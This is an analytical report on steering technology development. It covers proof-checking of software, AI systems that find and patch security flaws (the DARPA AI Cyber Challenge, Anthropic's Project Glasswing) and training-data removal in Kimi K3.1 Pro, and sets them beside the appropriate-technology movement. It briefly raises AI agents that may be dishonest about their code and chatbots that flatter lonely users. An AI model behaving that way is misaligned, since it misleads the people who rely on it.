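Engineers had proved properties of real software well before AI could help. ARIA cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into computer instructions), took six person-years. In an American military research programme, software verified in this way and running on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood teams of expert attackers. Amazon uses Lean to verify Cedar, the language its customers use to control who may do what in their systems.

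At 340 lines a year, verifying most software was never worthwhile. ARIA expects AI to change this, because finding proofs takes most of the effort and an AI system need not be trustworthy to do it. In a 2025 test that ARIA cites, Bursuc and colleagues gave ordinary language models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Models have improved greatly since then. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

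Even if AI made proofs easy to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a tenth of the work on seL4 had gone into its specification, and AI could now do the rest. The human work would fall from 27 person-years to 2.7, but an organisation with thousands of programs would still have to choose a few to verify. AI can draft specifications too, but people would need to check the drafts. Ammann accepts this point and is funding tools that help people write and inspect specifications.

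Attackers can also bypass a proof. A verified program may run on a faulty chip, or an employee may give away a password. ARIA estimates that attacks that rely purely on software cause 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime, so perfect software would leave more than half of it. ARIA is hiring the separate team of attackers partly for this reason.

There has been less progress in proving how AI systems behave. Ammann concedes that it may be out of reach to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She proposes having AI search instead for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is an energy-like quantity that falls at every step, which shows that a system must settle down, as a ball does in a bowl. This might work for a grid or a drone, where engineers can write good equations for the surroundings. It's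 hard to imagine an equivalent for a chatbot, because nobody can write an exact formula for flattering a lonely user or giving bad advice.

So far the method has mostly provided guarantees about what AI systems produce, such as proofs and programs, and few about the systems themselves. These guarantees still help with safety. A company that accepts only verified code from an AI agent has less need to know whether the agent is honest about the properties in the specification.

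### Does better proving raise general capability?

Much of the influence clearly runs the other way, from general capability to proving ability. An early version of Astra, OpenAI's next major general model, produced the company's ten mathematical results of August 2026, which came with Lean versions (Willison, 2026). The October papers also came from what OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". Proving ability therefore seems to rise as models get better at everything, the pattern Ren and colleagues warned funders about.

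It is less clear whether training on proofs also makes a model better at other things. It probably helps with programming, since a Lean proof is code, and with long chains of reasoning. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with proof tasks and one without, and comparing their scores on general tests. The companies' demand for these tasks suggests that they expect some wider benefit, but they may also want the publicity that mathematical results bring.

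Unlike a better prover, a better checker or specification tool doesn't make anyone's model more capable unless a developer trains on it, and ARIA wants developers to do that. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win" because models that are good at proving things would make his tools more useful. This is fair if the models would have become nearly as capable anyway, as he now believes. But a model that can reason about everything a program might do can also find an input that breaks it, so the same skill helps attackers.

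## AI that finds and repairs software flaws

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never allowed. To find one, a person or an AI model reads the code and looks for a case that its author forgot. Attackers and defenders both do this work. The attacker then uses the flaw to break in, while the defender writes a patch, a change to the code that corrects the mistake.

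Advocates of differential technology development usually ask which of two technologies should come first. Here attackers and defenders use the same technology, so advocates have to ask who should get it first. Attackers need only one open flaw, but a patch protects everyone who installs it. If an AI company gives defenders a strong model some months before attackers have anything as good, the defenders can fix flaws the attackers would have found.

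The benefit of finding flaws early depends on how fast people can repair them. Suppose defenders get a new model that finds 100 serious flaws in a program in the first week, and attackers get an equally good model six months later. If programmers repair ten flaws a month, the attackers will find 40 left. If programmers repair two a month, the attackers will find 88, and doubling the head start to a year would only reduce that to 76. Finding the flaws in a day instead of a week would hardly change these numbers. Attackers could also steal the defenders' list of dozens of unrepaired flaws.

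### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, worked with its health counterpart, ARPA-H, to run a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that had to work without human help to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and use. Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm that took part, explains that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and patching it correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy.

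DARPA (2024) put the contest's total prizes at $29.5 million. The final in August 2025 accounted for $8.5 million. Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung, won $4 million, Trail of Bits won $3 million, and the firm Theori won $1.5 million.

The organisers planted flaws in real programs so that they would know the right answers. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). DARPA's written results give 86 and 68 per cent instead. Those percentages match 54 and 43 out of 63, so the organisers may have later dropped seven flaws from the total. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent.

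The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C, the older language used to write most operating systems.

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per completed task, but that includes tasks that only proved a flaw existed, so it is not the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that ended up with a patch. A single system would cost less, because the seven teams were repeating one another's work. Even at $6,600 per flaw, the machines were cheap compared with programmers.

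Finalists had to agree to release their systems. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports that DARPA and ARPA-H gave out another $1.4 million right after the final to help people put the tools to use. That is under 5 per cent of the prize money, but the American small grants programme started spreading its results properly only after its last awards.

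### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began a much larger effort on 7 April 2026. It had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that such abilities will soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them, so defenders should have them first. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

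The partners shared up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

Anthropic then widened access in steps. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, far more than the 200 on its list.

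In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with a newer model, Mythos 5, through a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that someone who receives only a patch cannot steer the model towards an attack. In October the company set up three tiers of access for vetted security teams. The newest version costs those teams $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price.

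Defenders who depend on one company's restricted model can lose access without warning, while attackers who have downloaded a model keep it. During 2026 American export controls cut off access to Mythos 5, and the partners could do nothing about it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored access to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The results are impressive, but outsiders can't check most of what partners find in their own products.

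### What the public ledger records

Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own searches of open-source software. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps beside this ledger gave these totals for 2 November:

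| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers, after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers, without outside review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

(Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source program.)

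Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is the harshest reading of these numbers. He found 217 ledger entries marked "fixed", only 15 more than in early September. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but did not have that status, so about 4 per cent were marked fixed. For *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic for comment but had no reply by publication.

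*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard include those from maintainers who never replied to the report. Counting all 629 makes the fixed share about 12 per cent. This is the better figure for people who use the software, since it doesn't matter to them whether the maintainer replied. It could slightly overstate Anthropic's contribution, because it includes any patch made after a report, whoever prompted it.

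Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on flaws and ends its review by advertising its own products. Garrity also misread a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings. This is still embarrassing for the company, because many of the repeats had already gone out to maintainers as reports.

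The trend since spring offers some support to both sides. On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6 per cent, according to dashboard text preserved on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). Since then, the number of reports has tripled and the share patched has doubled. But over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no more arrived. Some of these will never need a patch because they are false alarms or too minor.

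### Who does the repairing

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can tell its paid staff to fix it. Many open-source programs are maintained by volunteers or small non-profit foundations, and usually nobody pays them to deal with a report. In May Anthropic reported that customers scanning their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos. It attributed the contrast with open-source projects to the difference between fixing one's own code and waiting for volunteers. Pay seems to matter, though it isn't the only factor. Linux kernel developers, most of whom are employed to do the work, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn.

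Anthropic has given most of its help as computing credits, up to $135 million against the $4 million in cash. That total includes the launch credits and another $35 million promised in August to groups that help open-source projects patch flaws, automate the work or make whole classes of attack impossible, which is also the aim of proving software correct. Credits help with drafting a patch, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking it.

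Flaws are found faster than they are fixed, mainly because a company can run a thousand searches at once, but each repair depends on one or two people who know the code. They have to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, change the program without breaking what its users rely on, test the change and release it. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. After the release, every user still has to install the new version, a step the dashboard doesn't measure.

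Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up either. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. Its new service, OSS Scanner, scans projects for free. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that the service sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. This clears Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers.

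Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, went through 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, while nine were still undecided. Outside firms had judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they count a finding as real even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer would never bother to fix it. Curl may also be a hard case, since people have been searching it for flaws for decades.

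Having the model write the patches would help only if the patches were good. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six complicated flaws. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and changed nothing else. Few patches passed, and many closed only some of the routes or satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But maintainers have to read every patch as long as some look right and are not.

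Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports, compared with 12 per cent of Anthropic's, but that amounts to 96 fixed flaws against Anthropic's 629. Anthropic could raise its percentage by reporting less, so the percentage is a poor target on its own. The stronger objection to mass reporting is that false alarms take up time that maintainers could have spent on serious flaws.

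In November Anthropic raised the pressure on maintainers by shortening its disclosure deadlines. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that some serious flaws have already outlasted the old deadline, which was three times as long. Their maintainers get 30 more days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) justifies the change by saying that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so none stays secret for months. If so, keeping flaws secret for longer protects nobody, but if this is only sometimes true, the policy will reveal some flaws that attackers would have missed. Anthropic says rediscovery is rising but doesn't give the rate, which would settle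 the question.

### Attacks in the same year

VulnCheck counted 93,450 software flaws published in 2026 by 9 November. That total is a poor measure of danger, because a flaw does harm only if attackers use it.

Of those flaws, VulnCheck traced 442 to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number would also be low if patches had arrived in time, which was the project's purpose.

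Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment within a month. On 3 November its head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attacks grow in step with the record number of patches (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining tools made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. A week later, the agency warned that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation (NCSC, 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

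The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack was new. The rise is therefore weak evidence for or against Glasswing. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed in an operating system for 27 years, but finding such flaws does not help an office that has not installed last year's patches.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, one of the agency's officials, expects attackers to keep the advantage for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. This is plausible, since an attacker loses nothing if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital might have to cancel operations if an agent breaks its systems while changing them.

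The best sign that defenders were gaining would be stronger models finding fewer serious flaws in code that people had already searched and repaired. Mozilla could test this with each new model. If 271 flaws in one version of Firefox became 50 and then 10, there would be fewer left to find. If every new model found another few hundred, defenders would only be keeping pace. Another good sign would be a fall in the number, not the share, of flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. It would also help to know how long users take to install patches, and whether that is less time than attackers need to exploit the flaws.

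None of these would show that early access was the cause. To show that, Anthropic would have to compare similar organisations that joined at different times. It admitted about 50 in April and 150 in June, but it picked the first group because their software was important, and two months is a short gap. A lottery among equally qualified applicants, like the one for stoves in Odisha, would have given a clearer answer at almost no cost.

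### Leaving a capability out

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried the opposite approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The effect of such a removal depends on how much hacking skill a model picks up without the material. In an invented example, if an old version of a model scores 30 per cent on a hacking test, and the new version would score 90 with the material and 80 without it, the removal would prevent 10 points of a 60-point gain.

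The new version would then keep five-sixths of its improvement over the old one, even without the material that teaches the subject directly. Most of its hacking skill would have to come from elsewhere, probably from its ability to read code and plan long tasks. A small drop like this is plausible, because Anthropic attributes the security skills of Mythos to general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer can't remove that kind of ability by deleting a subject from the training data, at least not without making the model a worse programmer. Deletion might work better when the danger comes from particular facts that a model couldn't work out for itself.

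The drop in the example might matter more than it looks, because the test is nearly too easy for the new version. The removal doubles the new version's failure rate, from 10 to 20 per cent. Suppose an attack needs five steps in a row, each as hard as one task on the test. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would complete all five in 59 per cent of attempts, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would do so in 33 per cent. The old version would do so in 0.2 per cent. But an attacker can usually try again, so the removal might not delay an attack for long.

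Moonshot's approach has two other drawbacks. Moonshot published the model itself on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further on the missing material. Any removal that makes a model worse at attacking software also makes it less useful to maintainers who want to check their own code.

Anthropic avoids both problems by keeping its models on its own computers. Its public model, Claude Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2, with filters that block risky uses. A company that publishes its models cannot restrict public use this way.

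If the real numbers resemble those in the example, removing the material causes only a short delay. The 10 points are a sixth of the gain from one version to the next, so if the two versions were six months apart and scores rose steadily, the removal would set the model back by a month. In a month, maintainers could fix about 100 flaws at the pace they have been patching those Anthropic reports.

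## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Some of the seven results are much more settled than others, since Denmark stopped subsidising wind turbine purchases around 1989, while Anthropic's help for software defenders is only eight months old. The table shows where each result stood in December 2026.

| Case | Who chose the technology | Who paid, and for how long | Who had to adopt it | Incumbent | What happened when support ended | Best estimate of the difference it made |
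|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American small grants | State panels and federal staff, from applicants' proposals | Department of Energy, about 1978–81 | Households and firms willing to copy a project | Oil, gas and grid electricity | No new awards; some advice work continued | 2 million barrels of oil without copying, 22.5 million on the forecast |
| Treadle pump | A charity's engineer, then IDE after a trial with farmers | Donors for promotion, about 15 years; farmers for the pumps | Small farmers | Scoops and bought water, later diesel pumps | Sales fell in two districts that IDE left | Unknown; IDE's dealers sold perhaps 200,000 of 1.3 million pumps |
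| Improved cookstoves | Government institutes | Indian government and households, 1983–2002; mostly households in China, from 1982 | Rural cooks | Open fires and traditional stoves | Few Indian stoves lasted; Chinese makers kept selling | In Odisha, two to four extra clean meals a week and no lasting fall in smoke; no estimate for China |
| Danish wind turbines | Craftsmen, then buyers who could read test results | Danish state, from 1979 into the 2000s; American tax credits, 1981–85 | Farmers, cooperatives and the utilities that bought the power | Oil, coal and planned nuclear stations | California's market collapsed; Danish building later almost stopped | Wind power perhaps a decade earlier |
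| Human feedback | Safety researchers at OpenAI | OpenAI from 2017, then most AI companies | AI developers and their customers | Training on example answers alone | No end so far; sales pay for it | AI progress a few days to two months faster; effect on safety unknown |
| Machine-checked proof | Computer scientists and mathematicians | Microsoft from 2013, charities from 2023, ARIA until 2027 | Mathematicians, AI developers, programmers | Human checking and software tests | Charities took over from Microsoft | Probably one free checker in place of several private ones |
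| AI repair of software flaws | DARPA and Anthropic | DARPA for two years, to 2025; Anthropic from April 2026 | Maintainers, then every user | Human reviewers | DARPA's finalists released their tools | At most 629 open-source patches from Anthropic's reports; effect on attacks unknown |

The last column is the weakest. Only the Odisha figure comes from an experiment. The rest are forecasts, guesses by people with a stake in the answer, or counts that include things that would have happened anyway.

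### Spending on invention and on spread

Governments that paid only for invention got little lasting use from it. The American grants programme did almost nothing to publicise its projects until the awards had stopped, and hardly anyone wanted to buy the very large turbines that NASA and the German research ministry had paid for. In Bangladesh the pump already worked when IDE found it, so donors could put nearly all their money into selling it.

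Spreading a bad product doesn't help, of course. India's government got stoves into 34 million kitchens, and most of them fell apart.

Human feedback doesn't fit this pattern. No donor or agency had a budget for spreading it, yet five years after the first paper it was in a product that millions of people used. Its inventors worked for a company looking for something to sell, and the company's product staff promoted it as IDE's actors and film crew had promoted the pump. An inventor probably needs an outside promoter only when he can't reach customers himself, as was the case for most American grantees.

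### Whose purposes the technology served

People kept using a technology when it gave them something they already wanted, such as income from a turbine or certainty about a proof. It also helped when the developers were users themselves. Danish builders ran their own turbines, and mathematicians wrote Lean's library because they wanted to work with it. Most of the people who designed India's stoves, apart from the women of Nada, didn't have to cook on them.

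*Appropriate Technology* (Peterson, 2008) describes a water pump that was, unusually, powered by children at play. A South African company attached a playground roundabout to the pump, so that turning it would fill a 2,500-litre tank about seven metres above the ground. More than a thousand were in use in five countries. Each cost several thousand dollars, and a charity often raised the money. Peterson reports doubts about the price and a worry that children would learn to treat water as a toy.

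The physics seems a bigger problem than either. If the water lies 40 metres down, filling the tank once takes about 1.2 million joules. Children pushing with a combined useful output of 50 watts would need more than six hours, even without friction. Children stop playing when they get bored, but a village needs water every day, so somebody else would end up pushing.

Software repair is harder to fit with the other cases. Maintainers and Anthropic both want the programs to be secure, but maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported because they lack the time. A technology can serve its users' aims and still go unused if it creates extra work for them.

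### Inspections and counts

Programs that paid for verified results worked better than programs that paid for delivery. A Chinese county had to pass an inspection of its kitchens, and a Danish buyer in effect needed an approved turbine to collect the subsidy. Indian officials only had to report the stoves installed, and carbon-credit companies only had to estimate what their stoves would save.

The treadle pump is the exception. IDE's inspectors tested for durability, but buyers cared more about price, so its dealers lost customers to flimsier pumps. China's inspectors made a different mistake by measuring fuel use but not smoke.

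The choice of test matters more when a bad product harms people other than the buyer. A farmer with a flimsy pump bears the loss himself, so IDE could reasonably defer to him and sell him a cheap one. A funder who pays for clean air or secure software can't leave the standard to the buyer, because a low standard also harms neighbours and strangers.

### A rival that keeps improving

The treadle pump lost much of its price advantage when cheap Chinese engines arrived. Its makers could do little in response, because the pump already cost only a few dollars and human legs produce limited power.

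Wind turbines were an exception to the pattern because they kept getting cheaper while steam power stations had stopped improving. Training with human feedback fits the pattern even less well, because the models it was meant to make safer improved enormously and the method became more valuable. Developers apply it to each new model rather than using it in place of one, so it becomes more useful as models improve. Proof checkers have gained in the same way, since better AI models write more proofs that need checking. Improvements in an established technology can therefore help tools that are used with it, even though they tend to hurt alternatives that compete with it.

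### When the movement ended

Writers disagree about when the movement declined. Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, dates it to 4 November 1980, when Ronald Reagan won the presidency. Korhonen (2019), in *Technology in a Post-Growth World*, thinks the movement had largely dropped out of view by the late 1980s. Polak (2010), in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, says it died "peacefully in its sleep" around 2000.

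Winner and Polak date the movement's end twenty years apart because they were describing different things. Winner meant American public interest, which disappeared within months, and Polak meant the aid organisations, which lasted until their donors lost patience. An explanation of one decline may not apply to the other.

The number of organisations kept growing for several years after Schumacher died in 1977, which counts against the common suggestion that the movement fell apart because of his death.

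### Tinkerers and entrepreneurs

Polak blames "well-intentioned tinkerers" who did not design for a market. He recalls meeting a young engineer who was designing a frame for African farmers that could serve as a plough, a cultivator or a cart. The engineer had no idea what it would cost. The project later wasted millions of dollars on a tool that small farmers could not afford. As far as Polak knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had ever reached more than 10,000 of the people who needed them.

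Polak also reports that the German organisation GATE and the Dutch organisation TOOL closed when donors gave up on them, and that Appropriate Technology International in the United States lost its funding from Congress. He attributes the survival of the group Schumacher founded partly to donations from admirers of *Small Is Beautiful*.

His explanation fits the American grants well. Many grantees were inventors with no plan to sell anything, and the successful projects were mostly demonstrations of equipment already on the market. It also fits his own pump, whose designer started with a target price.

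Danish wind power is a serious problem for Polak's claim that the movement failed because tinkerers led it instead of hard-nosed entrepreneurs. A carpenter, a school and a group of volunteers started the Danish industry, and they were clearly tinkerers. California had plenty of hard-nosed entrepreneurs at the same time, and many of them sold turbines that didn't work. The Danes had customers who lived beside the machines and published their breakdowns, which seems to have mattered more than the founders' temperament. Polak's own pump was entrepreneurial, but it also needed $7 million to $12 million from donors for marketing.

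Polak's essay gets some facts wrong. It names Pat Brown as the movement's supporter in California, when it was his son Jerry. It also dates the movement from 1973 but lists Nehru, who died in 1964, among the politicians inspired by it. The claim about 10,000 users leaves out government programmes. Akubue's *Appropriate Technology for Socioeconomic Development in Third World Countries* reports that India had installed about two million dung digesters since 1981. That figure counts units and has all the weaknesses of India's stove figures, but it is far above 10,000.

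Kaplinsky's *Schumacher Meets Schumpeter* (2009) gives a version of Polak's argument that depends less on personalities. He calls the spread of appropriate technology an "act of charity" that remained marginal to governments and companies. Later, incomes rose among the very poor, and Chinese and Indian firms learned to design for them, so products for poor customers became an ordinary way to make a profit. On this account, entrepreneurs of the 1970s had good reason to ignore villages, because the customers there did not yet have enough money.

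The small diesel engine is a good example of Kaplinsky's point. It was cheap, simple to repair and made in a poor country for poor buyers. It partly met the movement's goals, although the movement had nothing to do with it.

### Cheap oil and the politics of the 1980s

Korhonen thinks the movement's vision was technically sound and popular, but that right-wing, pro-business politics killed it. Cheaper oil and coal then made the ordinary choices too convenient to give up.

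Cheap fuel makes a device less worth buying if its main benefit is saving fuel. Suppose a solar water heater costs $1,200 and saves four barrels of oil a year. At $30 a barrel, it pays for itself in ten years. At $15, roughly the price after the 1986 oil price crash, it takes twenty years, and the heater may have worn out by then.

But the oil price crash doesn't explain the end of the American grants. The Reagan administration made a political decision to remove their budget in 1981, when oil still cost more than $30 a barrel. In California the tax credits ended just before the crash, so it's impossible to say from that case alone how much damage each did. Denmark helps to separate the two, because Danish turbine makers faced the same oil price but had a 1985 agreement that kept some orders coming. The Danish industry shrank but survived, while the American one mostly disappeared. Politics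 seems to have mattered more than oil, at least in wind.

Neither cause explains much in poor countries. India's government paid for stoves until 2002, and the treadle pump did best in the early 1990s. The market-oriented policies of the time even helped Bangladeshi farmers, who got the engines they wanted once the government lifted its import restrictions.

### Vague aims and fashion

Korhonen reports another view, which he attributes to Willoughby and to Witold Rybczynski's *Paper Heroes*, that the movement was partly a fad and never defined "appropriate." Rybczynski's book came out in 1980, near the movement's peak, so it is better evidence of what critics disliked at the time than of what later went wrong.

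Appropriate technology was loosely defined. In 1978 the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *An Introduction to AT* described the idea as "vague and elusive" at its edges. Peterson notes that "soft technology" meant renewable energy to some people and, to others, rules and methods that exist only in people's heads. Robin Clarke, a British advocate, listed thirty-five criteria for soft technology and treated them as one coherent system, but Winner replies that good things often conflict. Wood stoves are small and decentralised but have badly polluted the air in some places, and some of the worst sweatshops in history were labour-intensive.

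Vague aims don't separate the successes from the failures. India's stove programme failed despite having an exact efficiency standard, while Danish turbine builders did well without an agreed philosophy. Vagueness probably did more harm to the movement as a whole, because officials defending its budget could not easily explain what the country would lose without it.

Willoughby's own view is more favourable to the movement than Korhonen's summary suggests. He wrote that the lack of an agreed theory made the movement's weaknesses worse, but in a later chapter of the same book, *A Review of Plausible Criticisms* (Willoughby, 1990), he dismisses most of the objections. He takes seriously mainly the political ones, which cast doubt on whether the approach could spread beyond marginal use.

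The criticism that the movement was just a fashion fits its American branch better. When Winner visited the New Earth Exposition in Boston in May 1978, hundreds of organisations had stalls. At least a dozen sold wood-burning stoves, and others sold jogging shoes, hot tubs and herbal cosmetics. Apart from a few environmental groups, hardly anyone was there for a political cause. Many visitors were probably shopping, and shoppers move on to new things. Fashion can't explain the aid organisations, which continued for another two decades.

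### Second-best technology

Akubue puts more weight on status. Professionals and officials in poor countries suspected that rich countries wanted to hold them back with inferior machines. He points out that the rich and powerful usually led the campaigns against appropriate technology, rather than the poor, who stood to gain most from it.

Some of the opposition had better grounds than pride. Kaplinsky summarises the economist Richard Eckaus's argument that only a few efficient ways of making any product exist at one time. Engineers in Europe and North America had developed nearly all of them, and they designed for high wages and large factories. A more labour-intensive method could then use both more workers and more capital per item, in which case a poor country would lose by choosing it.

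Stigma explains the behaviour of officials much better than that of buyers. Bangladeshi officials kept out Chinese engines because they thought them inferior, and farmers bought them eagerly once they could. The same farmers had chosen the cheapest grade of treadle pump. In the stove surveys, cooks complained about smoke and breakages, and nothing suggests that they were ashamed of a mud stove. If stigma harmed the movement, it did so mainly by discouraging the governments and scientific institutions that might have paid for better designs.

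### Power and politics

Winner's deeper explanation is that the movement relied on what he calls the better mousetrap theory. Its members built a solar house or a windmill and expected neighbours to copy it until the country no longer needed nuclear power stations. They gave little thought to how the companies and agencies that controlled energy would resist. Many of the devices were also no better than what they were meant to replace. Winner writes that visitors to demonstration sites got used to hearing that the windmill was being repaired that day. He doubts that one election should have been enough to end a movement that only partly depended on federal money, but it was, because the members had never organised to defend themselves.

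In a related complaint about aid, Real Life says that Schumacher did not discuss how colonial rule had made poor countries poor. Akubue adds that existing policies favour capital-intensive technology, so small machines compete at a disadvantage until governments change those policies.

Denmark is the best evidence for this explanation, because its turbine owners were organised and its government made utilities buy their power. In Germany, energy companies were hostile to wind power.

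Two other cases weaken the political explanation. India's stoves had the full support of a national government for nineteen years, so political backing alone was not enough. The South American movement grew up amid political repression and new forms of activism, so it was politically aware. According to *Technology For Autonomy And Resistance*, a study of that movement, it built its own networks and adapted the ideas to the region, but still struggled with scarce money, indifferent scientific institutions and fading interest abroad.

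Polak's and Winner's explanations work best together. A technology outlasted its promoters when buyers would pay for it, or when organised supporters could keep public money coming. The treadle pump had buyers. Danish turbines had both buyers and supporters, but still stalled when a new government changed the terms. Most American grantees had neither, and the same is probably true of most of the groups that closed. The AI cases have not yet been tested in this way. Human feedback has buyers, but volunteers who repair free software depend on a company's willingness to keep helping them.

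### What remains in buildings and design

Korhonen argues that the movement achieved more than people remember. He writes that builders increasingly use passive solar heating, which means placing windows, walls and floors so that the sun warms a house without pumps or panels. He also traces eco-design, the practice of planning products to do less environmental damage, largely to ideas the movement tested first. He gives no figures for either claim.

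Some evidence supports a modest version of this. The National Center for Appropriate Technology still audits buildings and reviews construction plans for ways to save energy, according to Real Life. In 1970s Britain, architecture schools let students experiment with self-sufficient houses, and an Open University course introduced the movement's ideas to more than 900 technology and design students a year. Polak names two later courses on design for poor customers, at Stanford and MIT, and thinks this newer approach builds on the movement's work. Design researchers still use the term "appropriate technology". *Appropriate Technologies* (Keenan, Gooding and Phillips, 2025), for example, uses it to discuss ecology and citizenship.

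Korhonen's evidence shows that the movement's ideas reached designers, but not that buildings would be different without them. People knew how to face a window towards the sun long before 1973, and the oil embargo gave governments a reason to save heat. The evidence for wind turbines is far better, because historians can trace one blade design from the Tvind School to the manufacturers who used it. A similar link from a solar house of the 1970s to a modern building code would make Korhonen's case much stronger.

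Winner thinks the movement's real achievement was making engineers and planners more likely to ask whether a project was sustainable or of a human scale. In that sense, he writes, it "succeeded admirably". He may be right, but he was writing in the mid-1980s, too early to know whether these questions would change what people built.

### How much seven cases can prove

It is easy to find false patterns in only seven cases. If a coin toss decided whether each case had some irrelevant feature, there would be a one in eight chance that the feature separated the successes from the failures with at most one exception. Someone who considered twenty such features would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one false pattern. All four patterns in this comparison have exceptions, so they deserve some suspicion.

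The cases are a skewed sample, because they are well known and people write about spectacular successes and expensive failures. A village tool that worked modestly for thirty years, or a safety method that three researchers tried and dropped, leaves few documents. The AI cases also overlap. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, whose models wrote some of the longest Lean proofs and whose engineers run the search for software flaws. Counting these as three independent results overstates the evidence.

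Changes within a single case are more convincing than comparisons between cases. The clearest examples are the changes in California's turbine orders after the tax credits ended and in pump sales after IDE withdrew, but in both places something else changed at about the same time.

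## Choosing which AI capabilities to favour

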